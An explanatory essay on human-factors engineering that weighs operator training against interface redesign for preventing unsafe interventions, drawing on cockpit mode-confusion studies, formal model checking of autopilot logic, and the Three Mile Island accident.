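# Operator Training versus Interface Design as Remedies for Unsafe Intervention

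## What is an unsafe intervention, and what can training or design do about it?

Much of the machinery in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants runs under automatic control, while a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Stepping in can do harm if the operator shuts off the wrong engine, overrides a correct action, or restarts a machine after misreading its state. Since the 1940s, specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have offered two remedies: train the operator better, or redesign what the operator sees and can do. They disagree about which should come first and how much either can achieve.

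A 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, shows the problem. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude on the autopilot, which is an ordinary command. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the pilot had entered earlier, the command also put the autopilot into "open descent". In this mode the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds the chosen speed by pitching the nose down, and altitude limits programmed earlier no longer apply. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle they could not recover, and the aircraft came down short of the runway.

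An unsafe intervention is an operator's action on an automated system (a stop, override, takeover, restart, or the disabling of a function) that leaves the system in more danger than another available action, or no action, would have. Because the definition compares actions, a bad outcome alone does not make an intervention unsafe, and calling an intervention unsafe does not assign blame. The pilot at Bangalore changed a setting, while the pilot of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 tried to overcome the autopilot by force. The journalist David Learmount reported that the fatal accident at Nagoya finally prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration to set up a review of cockpit automation.

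### The operator's view of the machine

Both pilots were doing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed, instead of controlling it continuously. A driver using cruise control does a small version of the same job. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) called their own profession "neophytes" at designing for supervisory control. They admitted that researchers knew little about how errors arise between supervisor and computer.

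The supervisor learns the system's state, and acts on it, through the interface, which consists of displays, alarms, controls and their feedback. In a car, the interface is the dashboard, the pedals and arguably the sound of the engine. Sarter and Woods note that cockpit designers may have removed cues like engine sound, such as throttle levers that move by themselves.

A mode is a system state that changes what an input does. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a different character. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display, and the active mode determined which one the number meant. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees.

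A hidden state is a fact about a system that determines what an action will do but that the interface does not show. For example, if a television takes ten seconds to start and has no indicator light, its screen is black both when it is off and when it is starting. Pressing the power button turns it on in the first case and off in the second. The cockpit at Bangalore had an indicator for the open-descent mode, so the mode was not hidden in this strict sense, but the pilot, expecting no change, may not have been watching the indicator.

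People's expectations of a system depend on their user model, their working account of how it behaves, learned from manuals, training and experience. Someone who turns a thermostat to maximum to warm a room faster has a user model in which the setting controls the rate of heating, which is wrong for most heating systems. An automation surprise occurs when automation works as designed but does something its operator did not expect. For example, a driver new to a car that cuts its engine at red lights may conclude at the first one that the car has stalled.

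### Slips and mistakes

An operator's error is either a slip, in which they intend the right action but perform the wrong one, or a mistake, in which they do what they intended but the intention was wrong. The difference matters for the choice of remedy.

Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, describes the best-known slip in the field. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated why pilots and copilots of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s kept retracting the wheels after landing instead of the flaps, the hinged wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. He found that the two controls were side by side and in most cases were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the error.

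Chapanis proposed separating the controls and giving them distinct shapes. The immediate wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground, and manufacturers worldwide later adopted the shapes as standard. Roscoe wrote half a century afterwards, largely from memory and correspondence, and gives no counts, so his claims about how often crews made this mistake are recollections, not measurements. The C-47 is still a useful comparison because its crews presumably knew no more about wheels and flaps than the others did, which makes a lack of knowledge an unlikely cause.

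*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947) includes the case of a B-17 pilot who misread an airspeed dial. The bomber was climbing steeply after a dive, with speed to spare, when the pilot glanced at the dial, read 90 miles per hour instead of the true 190, and mistakenly pushed the nose down hard, straining the aircraft and crew. The dial's outer scale ran only to 100, and the hundreds appeared in a small window. Pushing the nose down is correct when an aircraft is about to stall, so more drill in stall recovery might only have made this pilot push sooner.

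Fitts and Jones classed some instrument errors as "reversal errors", in which the pilot reads an instrument backwards and makes a correction that increases the fault. For example, when the aircraft banks left, the pilot thinks it is banking right and rolls it further left. They counted 47 reversals among 270 instrument errors, or 17%.

Mode errors don't fit well into the distinction between slips and mistakes. At Bangalore, the pilot reasonably intended to descend to a lower altitude and reached for the right control. The error can be called a slip, because the action was wrong for the mode, or a mistake, because the action rested on a false belief. Either way, the pilot needed to know the 200-foot rule, which an instructor can teach, and the aircraft's position relative to it at that moment, which only the interface can supply.

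### What each remedy changes

Training changes the operator's knowledge, skill and habits, while design changes what the interface shows, what the operator can do, and what an action does. The shaped levers changed what the interface shows, by touch instead of sight. A pilot reaching for the flap lever could feel that they had found the landing gear lever instead.

Procedures and warnings fall between training and design. A checklist is equipment, but it works only if someone uses it, and a warning light adds to the display but still relies on the operator to notice it, interpret it and choose a response.

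Operators also have to recall what they learned in training at the right moment. Sarter and Woods put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight that included an aborted take-off. The autothrottle was setting engine thrust automatically, and pilots had to disconnect it to get full manual control. Thirteen did not realise this and left it connected. Some of the thirteen could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing; Sarter and Woods call such knowledge "inert". Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. So a procedure can prevent an unsafe intervention even when the operator does not understand the automation, provided the operator recognises which procedure applies.

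Cost and speed also affect the choice. Roscoe judged that design can make the greatest and most abrupt differences in performance, but that managers can improve selection and training more readily, and that revised procedures bring quicker though usually smaller gains. An airline with a confusing cockpit has to keep flying it, but can change its training syllabus without waiting for the manufacturer. This helps explain why training has stayed attractive even to people who think design is more effective.

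### "Pilot error" and the start of the dispute

Paul Fitts, who took charge of a new psychology branch at Wright Field in 1945, worked on both training and design. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) lists Fitts's three main remedies as training, design and automation, and says training at first seemed ideal and inexpensive. Yet the studies that made Fitts well known pointed towards design. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (The Mobility Forum, 2022) recounts that Fitts and Richard Jones gathered accounts of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls and 270 in reading instruments.

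Fitts and Jones asked pilots to describe anonymously, and in detail, an error they had made or watched someone else make. For the instrument study they interviewed a hundred pilots and drew further cases from 524 printed forms, 187 of which contained a usable one. The altimeter was the worst of the instruments. Thirty-six pilots reported misreading it by exactly 1,000 feet, usually believing themselves higher than they were. Experience gave little protection, since first pilots had made at least 125 of the 270 errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper instrument design should eliminate most such errors, once researchers had done much more work on what people need from a display.

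Dekker, in *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, credits Fitts and Jones with finding that cockpit features systematically influenced how pilots erred. That is a fair reading of the pattern, but the data alone do not establish the case for design. Fitts and Jones acknowledge that they began by assuming that many "pilot errors" are really due to the instruments. They did not compare training with cockpit redesign, and they could collect only errors that somebody had noticed, survived and remembered. They sent their report to the officers responsible for training and wrote that its results could improve selection and training as well.

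Others at the time wanted both remedies. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, an undated newspaper story apparently about the control-error study, reports that half the errors involved operating the wrong control and that confusing flaps with wheels accounted for one in eight. In it, Robert Garrett, a senior accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, calls for standardised cockpits and more pilot training.

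The pattern also appeared outside wartime aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the same categories to errors with cars and computers, and found that the categories for control errors fit better than those for instrument-reading errors.

### Surprised pilots

By the 1980s, screens had replaced many of the dials in what pilots called the "glass cockpit", and a flight management computer could fly most of a route by itself. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on it agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

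Sarter and Woods put the same statement to Boeing 737-300 pilots at another point in the fleet's computerisation, and 67% agreed. (*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) attributes that figure to Airbus A320 pilots, but the original survey was of 737-300 pilots.) Less experienced pilots agreed more often. Agreement was 79% among pilots with under 1,200 hours on the aircraft. It was 72% among those new to glass cockpits and 42% among those who had flown one before, although this last group had only 19 members.

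Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated part of Wiener's survey in 1998 with 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline. These pilots had trained on the aircraft an average of five years earlier and had about 3,000 hours in automated aircraft. They still leaned towards agreement, with a mean of 3.37 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Again, pilots with more automated hours reported less surprise.

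These results may be skewed, because most pilots didn't reply and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Sarter and Woods received replies from only 135 of the 887 pilots they approached, and the response rate in the 1998 survey was about a fifth. A surprise is also not an unsafe intervention, and most surprised pilots presumably sort things out. The surveys do suggest that experience reduces surprise but doesn't eliminate it, which gives some support to both training and interface design.

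The incidents behind the percentages are more useful because they need different fixes. Fourteen reports to Sarter and Woods concerned functions that pilots rarely used and had never properly understood. Training could clearly help there. Another 28 described mode changes that the automation made without a crew command and that pilots found hard to track on their displays. The 54 reports about data entry arose mostly because the airline was running three slightly different software versions, each with its own format for the same instruction. Pilots could memorise all three formats, or the airline could install a single version.

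In another case, an air traffic controller told a crew on final approach to hold their altitude and turn left. The crew tried two other modes, but neither engaged, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. When Sarter and Woods set a similar task in the simulator, fourteen of the twenty pilots "knew" at least one inappropriate way to leave approach mode. Better training could correct that belief, and an interface that clearly showed how to leave the mode would make it matter less.

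Sarter and Woods traced such problems to faulty user models and opaque displays, and recommended work on both, along with fewer and simpler modes. That is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when money or time allows only one. The choice depends on whether training is enough to prevent a particular unsafe intervention, only helps, or cannot work. A pilot who has learned a wrong way out of approach mode may need only a better lesson. A pilot following uncommanded mode changes across several displays in a busy descent will probably do better with training, and better still with a clearer display. In the hard cases, two states look identical but call for opposite actions. A viewer facing the black television screen, for example, can know everything about the set and still not know whether to press the button.

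## Why can training not make up for some kinds of hidden state?

Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, developed a systematic way to search machines for traps like the black television screen. They tried it on the autopilot of a modern airliner and concluded that more training would not fix what they found. They were right that training could not enable pilots to predict reliably what this autopilot would do, but it might still have kept the pilots out of trouble.

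### Comparing a machine with its operator's model of it

In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann first describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. This suits autopilots because more than 80% of the code in a modern automatic flight control system consists of logical statements, such as "if the pilot presses this button while the aircraft is in that mode, change to another mode." The analyst then describes the user model in the same form, drawing on the manuals and training that pilots receive. The user model is normally simpler than the machine, which is not a fault in itself, because pilots don't need to know every line of an autopilot's code to fly with it.

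How simple the user model can safely be depends on the task specification, a statement of what the operator must be able to do or predict. Degani and Heymann illustrate this with a small imaginary machine. Pressing a button takes it from state 1 to state 5 through either state 2 or state 3, depending on a condition inside the machine. An operator who only has to reach state 5 can ignore the condition. But if state 2 does something dangerous, such as deploying the thrust reversers in flight, the operator has to know that the condition exists and see whether it currently holds. The operator needs training to learn about the condition and a display to see whether it holds, and neither is of use without the other.

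In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) sort the machine's events by what the operator can see. An observed event appears on the display and is represented separately in the user model. Masked events differ inside the machine but look the same to the operator, as when the same dashboard light warns of a loose fuel cap or a failing catalytic converter. An unobserved event appears neither on the display nor in the user model.

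The analyst can now run the two models side by side. Each event moves the machine model to its next state. If the operator can see the event, it also moves the user model, based on what the operator saw. Each step produces a pair of states, the machine's actual state and the state the operator believes it is in. The analyst searches all the pairs that any sequence of events can produce for error states, in which the operator believes the system is safe when it isn't, or the reverse, and for blocking states, in which the machine can do something that the user model rules out. The analyst may also find that one visible event leads to two different outcomes that the operator must tell apart to do the task. The user model then needs more detail, which training can provide only if that detail refers to something the operator can see.

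### One dial, two responses

The autopilot that Degani and Heymann examined has three main vertical modes. Hold Altitude keeps the aircraft level. Change Level flies it to the altitude the pilot has set on a dial. In Vertical Speed mode, the aircraft climbs or descends at a chosen rate, and stops at the dialled altitude only if that altitude is above a climbing aircraft or below a descending one. Otherwise it keeps climbing or descending without limit. A fourth mode, Capture, comes on automatically as the aircraft nears its target altitude and levels it off gently.

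Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet in Vertical Speed mode, Capture came on at 9,200 feet, and the aircraft is now passing 9,600. A controller asks the crew to go back down, and the pilot turns the dial to a lower altitude. If the new setting is 9,400 feet, the aircraft descends to 9,400 and levels off. If it is 9,000 feet, the autopilot drops the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing with no upper limit. Both settings are below the aircraft, and the pilot makes the same movement each time. The outcome depends on whether the new setting is above or below the altitude at which Capture came on, which the cockpit does not display.

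In the method's terms, the autopilot masks the difference between two events. Degani and colleagues worked out the autopilot's logic in long simulator sessions with a manufacturer's help, and they list five observed events and seven masked ones. When they combined the machine model with the user model in the training manual, they found two transitions out of Capture with the same label, "move GCP" (the guidance control panel, which has the dial). One leads to a climb with a limit and the other to a climb without one. They found a similar ambiguity in the wheel that sets vertical speed.

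Pilots can't memorize the deciding altitude, where the capture starts, because it changes from climb to climb. Degani and colleagues give a formula equivalent to starting the capture when the distance left to the target is v²/2a, where v is the rate of climb and a is the vertical acceleration used to level off. If we take a to be one-twentieth of gravity for illustration, an aircraft climbing at 3,050 feet per minute starts its capture about 800 feet below the target, while one climbing at half that rate starts only 200 feet below.

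Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, tested two user models of the same autopilot. In the "folk model", an aircraft in Capture always goes to whatever altitude is on the dial. Pilots could easily pick this up, because it is what usually happens. In the manual's model, turning the dial during Capture returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode, and the ordinary rule for that mode applies: the aircraft stops at the new altitude only if that altitude is ahead. For the aircraft at 9,600 feet, the two models give these predictions:

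| New setting | Folk model | Manual's model | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ft | Climbs to 9,800 | Climbs to 9,800 | Climbs to 9,800 |
| 9,400 ft | Descends to 9,400 | Climbs without limit | Descends to 9,400 |
| 9,000 ft | Descends to 9,000 | Climbs without limit | Climbs without limit |

Each model fails in one case, and they fail in opposite directions. Rushby asked whether some compromise could get every case right, but none can using only what the cockpit currently displays, because the correct rule depends on the altitude at which Capture came on.

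Degani and Heymann found a matching incident in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots report things that went wrong. In 1989 a crew climbing to 27,000 feet was passing 26,500 when a controller cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000 after the autopilot had entered Capture. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, slowly enough that neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet. The crew had expected the autopilot to behave as the folk model predicts. They were lucky that the controller asked, because an aircraft that strays from its assigned altitude may enter airspace assigned to another aircraft.

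Degani and Heymann concluded that problems of this type "cannot be sufficiently resolved with further training". Pilots of this autopilot knew neither the rule that determines whether the aircraft will level off nor the capture-start altitude on which the rule depends. Teaching them the rule would still leave them without that altitude. Degani and Heymann proposed that the cockpit display either the capture-start altitude, which the pilot would still have to use in a comparison, or whether the aircraft will level off. Rushby suggested adding a light beside the altitude window that comes on when a capture will occur, or changing the logic so that turning the dial during Capture engages Change Level.

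The crew in the incident proposed reprogramming the autopilot so that it could not climb above the last assigned altitude once the pilot had selected a lower one. Rushby objects that this would prevent the overshoot without giving pilots a simple and accurate account of the machine. That is true, but preventing the overshoot is most of what matters, because a confused pilot is better off at 27,000 feet than at 28,500.

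Manufacturers have been slow to make changes like these. Mumaw, a cognitive psychologist who has worked at Boeing and NASA, finds that autopilot interfaces on the newest airliners have changed little, although researchers have described their flaws for more than thirty years and a few redesigns have reduced pilots' errors. The causes are economic. For example, manufacturers want to keep a common type rating, so that pilots who qualify on one version of an aircraft can fly another. Training costs are among the reasons for leaving the interface alone, so training and redesign compete for money.

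### Could a pilot simply remember?

A pilot who looked at the altimeter the moment Capture came on, and remembered 9,200 feet, could tell the two cases apart. Rushby acknowledges this in a footnote but thinks it "feasible only in theory" and inconsistent with a pilot's real responsibilities. As Degani and Heymann explain, the mode changes without warning, so the pilot has to look for the switch, read the altitude while it is still moving on the display, and then remember the figure, because the display doesn't keep it.

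The case against training therefore rests partly on the limits of human memory and attention, not only on logic. Training can strengthen habits. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes existing industry guidance that crews should call out all mode changes, and an airline could ask them to add the altitude whenever Capture comes on. This is possible, but pilots would have to remember one more number through every climb and descent for the sake of a reset that rarely happens. That is a poor use of attention when a small light could do the job.

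### How much error is unavoidable

Where no feat of memory would help, the limit on training is strict. Suppose everything the operator has seen so far, the display's whole history and not just its present appearance, fits two possible states. State A has probability p, state B has probability 1 − p, and each calls for a different action. The operator can't respond differently to the two states, because nothing they have seen differs between them. Let q be the proportion of occasions on which they take the action that suits A. They are wrong when they take it in state B, and wrong when they fail to take it in state A, so their error rate is

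q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

This expression is linear in q, so its minimum is at one end of q's range. An operator who always acts as if the state were A errs with probability 1 − p, and one who always acts as if it were B errs with probability p. No operator, however skilled or well trained, can get the error probability below the smaller of these, min(p, 1 − p).

With p = 0.7, the minimum error rate is 30%. An operator who tosses a coin errs half the time, and one who tries to match the odds by acting for A on 70% of occasions errs 42% of the time. Training could bring either operator's error rate down to 30% by teaching them always to act for A. Reducing it further requires a change to the display or the machine.

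That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose that after a reset during Capture, the aircraft has a 70% chance of levelling off and a 30% chance of climbing without limit. The pilot cannot tell which will happen, and can either leave the autopilot alone or take over. Leaving it alone when it has dropped the capture causes 10 units of harm, and taking over needlessly causes 1. Always leaving it alone therefore causes an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm, while always taking over causes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Always taking over is the better policy, even though it is unnecessary 70% of the time. With these harms, it remains better until the chance of levelling off exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%.

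Operators are unlikely to discover such a policy for themselves, because most of their takeovers turn out to have been unnecessary, and a sensible person would conclude that they could stop taking over. An instructor who knows the consequences of each choice can teach the cautious default and explain why it so often looks mistaken.

The incorrect training manual comes close to providing such a default. Rushby found that a pilot who believed it would be surprised only when the aircraft leveled off unexpectedly, which does little harm after a request to descend. A pilot with the folk model, which is learned from ordinary flights, is surprised only when the aircraft fails to level off, which is dangerous. Pilots who believed the manual would therefore have been safer than pilots who relied on the folk model.

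Training can also teach the operator to run a test that reveals the state. The television viewer can wait ten seconds to see whether a picture appears. The pilot can turn the dial and watch which way the aircraft goes. In the example above, a test that always revealed the state would be worth running if the loss from running it were less than 0.7 units. At 300 feet per minute, the aircraft in the 1989 incident would have taken 20 seconds to climb 100 feet, so a crew that routinely checked that a descent had begun would probably have caught the error long before 28,500 feet. But a test takes time, and Degani and Heymann point out that pilots sometimes capture an altitude very close to the ground.

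An action that works in both states is better still. In Rushby's model of the autopilot, pressing the Change Level button always sends the aircraft towards the altitude on the dial and sets a limit there. A pilot who pressed it after every reset during Capture would not need to know when the capture began. The bound would no longer apply, because both states would call for the same action. This is a deduction from the model, and someone would have to try it in a simulator before teaching it.

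Knowing the rule alone might have helped the crew in 1989. Their new altitude was 3,000 feet below the old one. With the levelling-off acceleration assumed earlier, an aircraft must be climbing at nearly 6,000 feet per minute for a capture to begin that far from the target. A pilot who knew the rule could therefore have been almost certain that the autopilot would drop the capture. Controllers also tend to assign altitudes in whole thousands of feet, so a reset from 10,000 to 9,400 feet is unusual. The cases in which knowing the rule isn't enough lie in a fairly narrow range, and the incident that Degani and Heymann chose probably falls outside it.

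Their conclusion is therefore right about prediction but too strong about safety. The practical objection to relying on training is that pilots would have to remember the precaution on a rare and busy occasion, after many ordinary flights that seemed to confirm the folk model. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study could explain the automation in the debriefing but had not acted on that knowledge during the aborted take-off, which suggests that pilots may often fail to apply what they know in such situations.

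### Absent, inferable or missed

Operators can lack a fact about a system for different reasons, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes the interface does not show the fact. For example, it does not show the capture-start altitude, except at the moment when that is the aircraft's current altitude. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the control panel did not show the relief valve's true position, and led operators to believe the valve was closed when it had stuck open. Operators cannot learn such a fact by looking at the display, so training can only teach them defaults, tests and actions that work whatever the fact turns out to be.

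In other cases the operator can infer the fact with some effort. In Vertical Speed mode, this autopilot's display looks the same whether or not the climb has a limit. Degani and colleagues note that a pilot can work out which applies by comparing the current altitude with the setting on the dial, but that many pilots don't know this and have been surprised when the aircraft failed to level off. A short lesson would teach pilots this, but they would still have to compare figures on two different panels. A label showing whether the climb has a limit would make both the lesson and the comparison unnecessary.

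A third kind of fact is not strictly hidden, because it is on the display, but the operator misses it. Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 paper by Boeing researchers, who wrote that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. When a mode changes, a green box appears briefly around its name, yet the researchers reported that 30–40% of these changes went undetected. The quotation doesn't include how they measured detection, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it does suggest that displaying information is not a reliable way to inform the operator.

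Two other cases in the same article support the same conclusion. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers made the vertical mode change without a command from the pilot. The display announced every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from the intended flight path. In December 2007, a Boeing 737 captain reported that after the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake, the flight director had left the mode that follows a selected heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller gave them a new heading, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course.

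Sometimes the display changes too late to be useful. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a case from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet when the autopilot entered capture mode and a window that had shown "ALT" went blank. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which cancelled the capture. Nobody can read and interpret a display in that time. The captain saw the aircraft pass 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm", and levelled off at about 5,500. This diagnosis was wrong, because the capture had been armed.

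These figures also help estimate how reliably a pilot could remember when Capture came on. If pilots missed 35% of those transitions, the middle of the Boeing range, and correctly noted the altitude at all the others, the lowest possible error rate would be 0.35 × 0.3, or about one in ten. This uses the earlier 70–30 split and assumes that the misses were unrelated to which state followed. Training that halved the misses would halve that minimum too, but this gain assumes that a pilot who notices the change always reads the altimeter and remembers the number.

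An operator can also notice something without understanding it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a study by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, in which twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers tampered with the automation at several points to see who would notice. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) reports one result. The researchers put the aircraft into a cruise mode that would keep it from starting its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure that the right mode was active in time. Nine of the other 16 looked directly at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing about it.

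Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why. A brighter box around the mode name would probably have done little for the nine who had already looked at it. They may have needed an instructor to teach them what the mode did, or a display that read "will not descend" instead of an abbreviation. More lessons on what each mode means might not have helped the seven who did not look.

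Boeing's plan at the time combined better training with new interfaces. Mumaw recommended training in the short term because new interfaces would take longer to reach the fleet. He argued that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but too little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode, and that pilots needed a "simple but complete" mental model. That goal is reasonable for many functions, but Rushby's result rules it out for the autopilot that Degani and Heymann studied, because no model based on what the cockpit displays can be complete.

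### What automated checking has added

Degani and Heymann's comparison of two models is well suited to a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Rushby used one from Stanford University on the altitude-capture problem, with the rule that the pilot's belief about whether the climb had a limit should always match the truth. He reduced altitude to eleven levels, and the program found a violation in a fraction of a second after exploring a few hundred states.

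The usual alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. Rushby acknowledges that a test pilot may represent an airline pilot better than a few lines of code. But test pilots can fly only a limited number of scenarios, and the trap may be in one that nobody thought to try. Rushby notes that hardware engineers generally find more faults by exploring a simplified model completely than by partially testing the real thing. Rosenkrans reports that researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins only partially analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system, but still found hidden modes and pilot inputs that had no effect.

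Automated methods can also help decide what to teach and what to display. Degani and colleagues outline a procedure that starts with the crudest possible display and adds only the distinctions the task requires. In their example, a machine has three safe states and one dangerous one. Among the safe states, the operator only needs to tell one from the other two, because that determines which buttons are safe to press.

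Combéfis's thesis, *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (2013), defines "full-control determinism", a property without which no user model can keep a system's operator free of potential automation surprises. No manual will be good enough for a system that lacks this property, and the designers can find that out before anyone writes one. If a system has the property, Combéfis's algorithms generate the smallest adequate user model, which trainers can turn into a manual.

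All this works best on machines with a limited number of distinct states, but many systems have states that change continuously, such as the speed of a car or the voltage in a power grid. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) extend interface design to continuous systems with linear dynamics. They ask whether an operator could work out the quantities a task requires from the displayed readings and how fast those readings change. If a robot must stay above a minimum speed, displaying its position is enough, because speed is the rate at which position changes. Displaying only its acceleration is not enough, because the operator doesn't know the robot's starting speed.

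The method was tested on a standard 118-node model of a power grid, so it can handle reasonably large systems. But it assumes that operators can make sense of whatever information the interface contains, so a fact counts as known even if inferring it takes effort. The pilots who failed to compare the altimeter with the dial show that operators don't always make such inferences.

A realistic system can also have too many states for a program to explore, particularly when the states include numerical quantities. Rushby searches for faults without trying to prove that there are none, which lets him leave out most of the detail. His MD-88 model tracks only the pitch mode and whether the capture is armed. A simplified model may not match the aircraft, though, and he admits that he doesn't know whether his matches the real MD-88.

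In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) found the same trade-off across the field. Models that include more of the operator's thinking or tasks are harder to check. Few tools can handle uncertainty, so most can show that a surprise is possible but can't estimate how often it will happen, which an airline would want to know before paying for a new display.

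The user model is the hardest part to get right. Rushby checks plausible beliefs, such as those a manual would encourage, rather than the beliefs of any particular pilot. He accepts that the method cannot reveal problems that arise when an operator fails to recall the right model or has too much else to attend to. Wang and Pinto describe a proposal to build user models from questionnaires and refine them until the analyst has the smallest one that is safe, but they conclude that extracting an accurate model from a real operator remains a challenge. A clean result from a model checker therefore holds only for pilots who believe what the analyst assumed and remember it under pressure. Researchers still have to question pilots and watch them fly to find out what they believe.

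## What do accidents show about trained operators who could not see the system's state?

A model checker can find design flaws that could mislead an operator, but only accidents and simulators show how trained people behave when they encounter them. Investigators have examined three cases at length: the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the collision of the US destroyer *John S. McCain* in 2017, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In each case, qualified operators misunderstood what the machine was doing, and both the training and the equipment were changed afterwards.

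### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling pipes, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

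The operators saw a light go out on the control panel and assumed that the valve had shut. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. The operators also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that is connected to the cooling pipes and normally holds water under a cushion of steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones.

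Coolant poured out through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so the staff took a high level in the pressurizer to mean that water covered the core. This assumption held until a leak opened at the top of the pressurizer. Water then surged up towards the leak, filling the pressurizer while the system as a whole emptied.

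The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam, a small disturbance can cause a large jump in pressure and damage the pipes. Their training had not prepared them for a rising water level combined with falling pressure. The Kemeny Commission found that the simulator they had trained on could not reproduce that combination.

Emergency pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident, sending in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators shut one pump down and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Later they turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure dropped. The core overheated and partly melted. Little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest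 X-ray.

Cutting back the emergency water was an unsafe intervention because doing nothing would have been better. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators couldn't see the valve's position, but they had some means of working it out. The pipe leading away from the valve was hot, and one emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open. The operators discounted this because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident and the pipe usually read high. Gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant were behind the main panel. A colleague who arrived around the change of shift noticed the high temperatures and closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. The error bound for indistinguishable states therefore doesn't strictly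 apply, since a newcomer with the same instruments reached the right answer, though only after more than two hours.

Even without knowing whether the valve was open, the operators could also have protected the core by keeping the emergency water on. If the valve was open, the water would have saved the core. If it was closed, the pressurizer might have filled, which was undesirable but much less serious than a melted core. An instructor could have taught them to keep the water on by default, but they had learned the opposite.

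In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced almost the same fault when the plant lost feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. Mike Derivan was their shift supervisor, and his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues what its title says. According to the Kemeny Commission, the Davis-Besse operators cut back their emergency water, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. They were luckier because their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, wrote a memorandum warning that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel and asking the company to send operators clear instructions. The instructions never reached Three Mile Island. Training the operators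 there better would only have required passing on what had already been learned from Davis-Besse.

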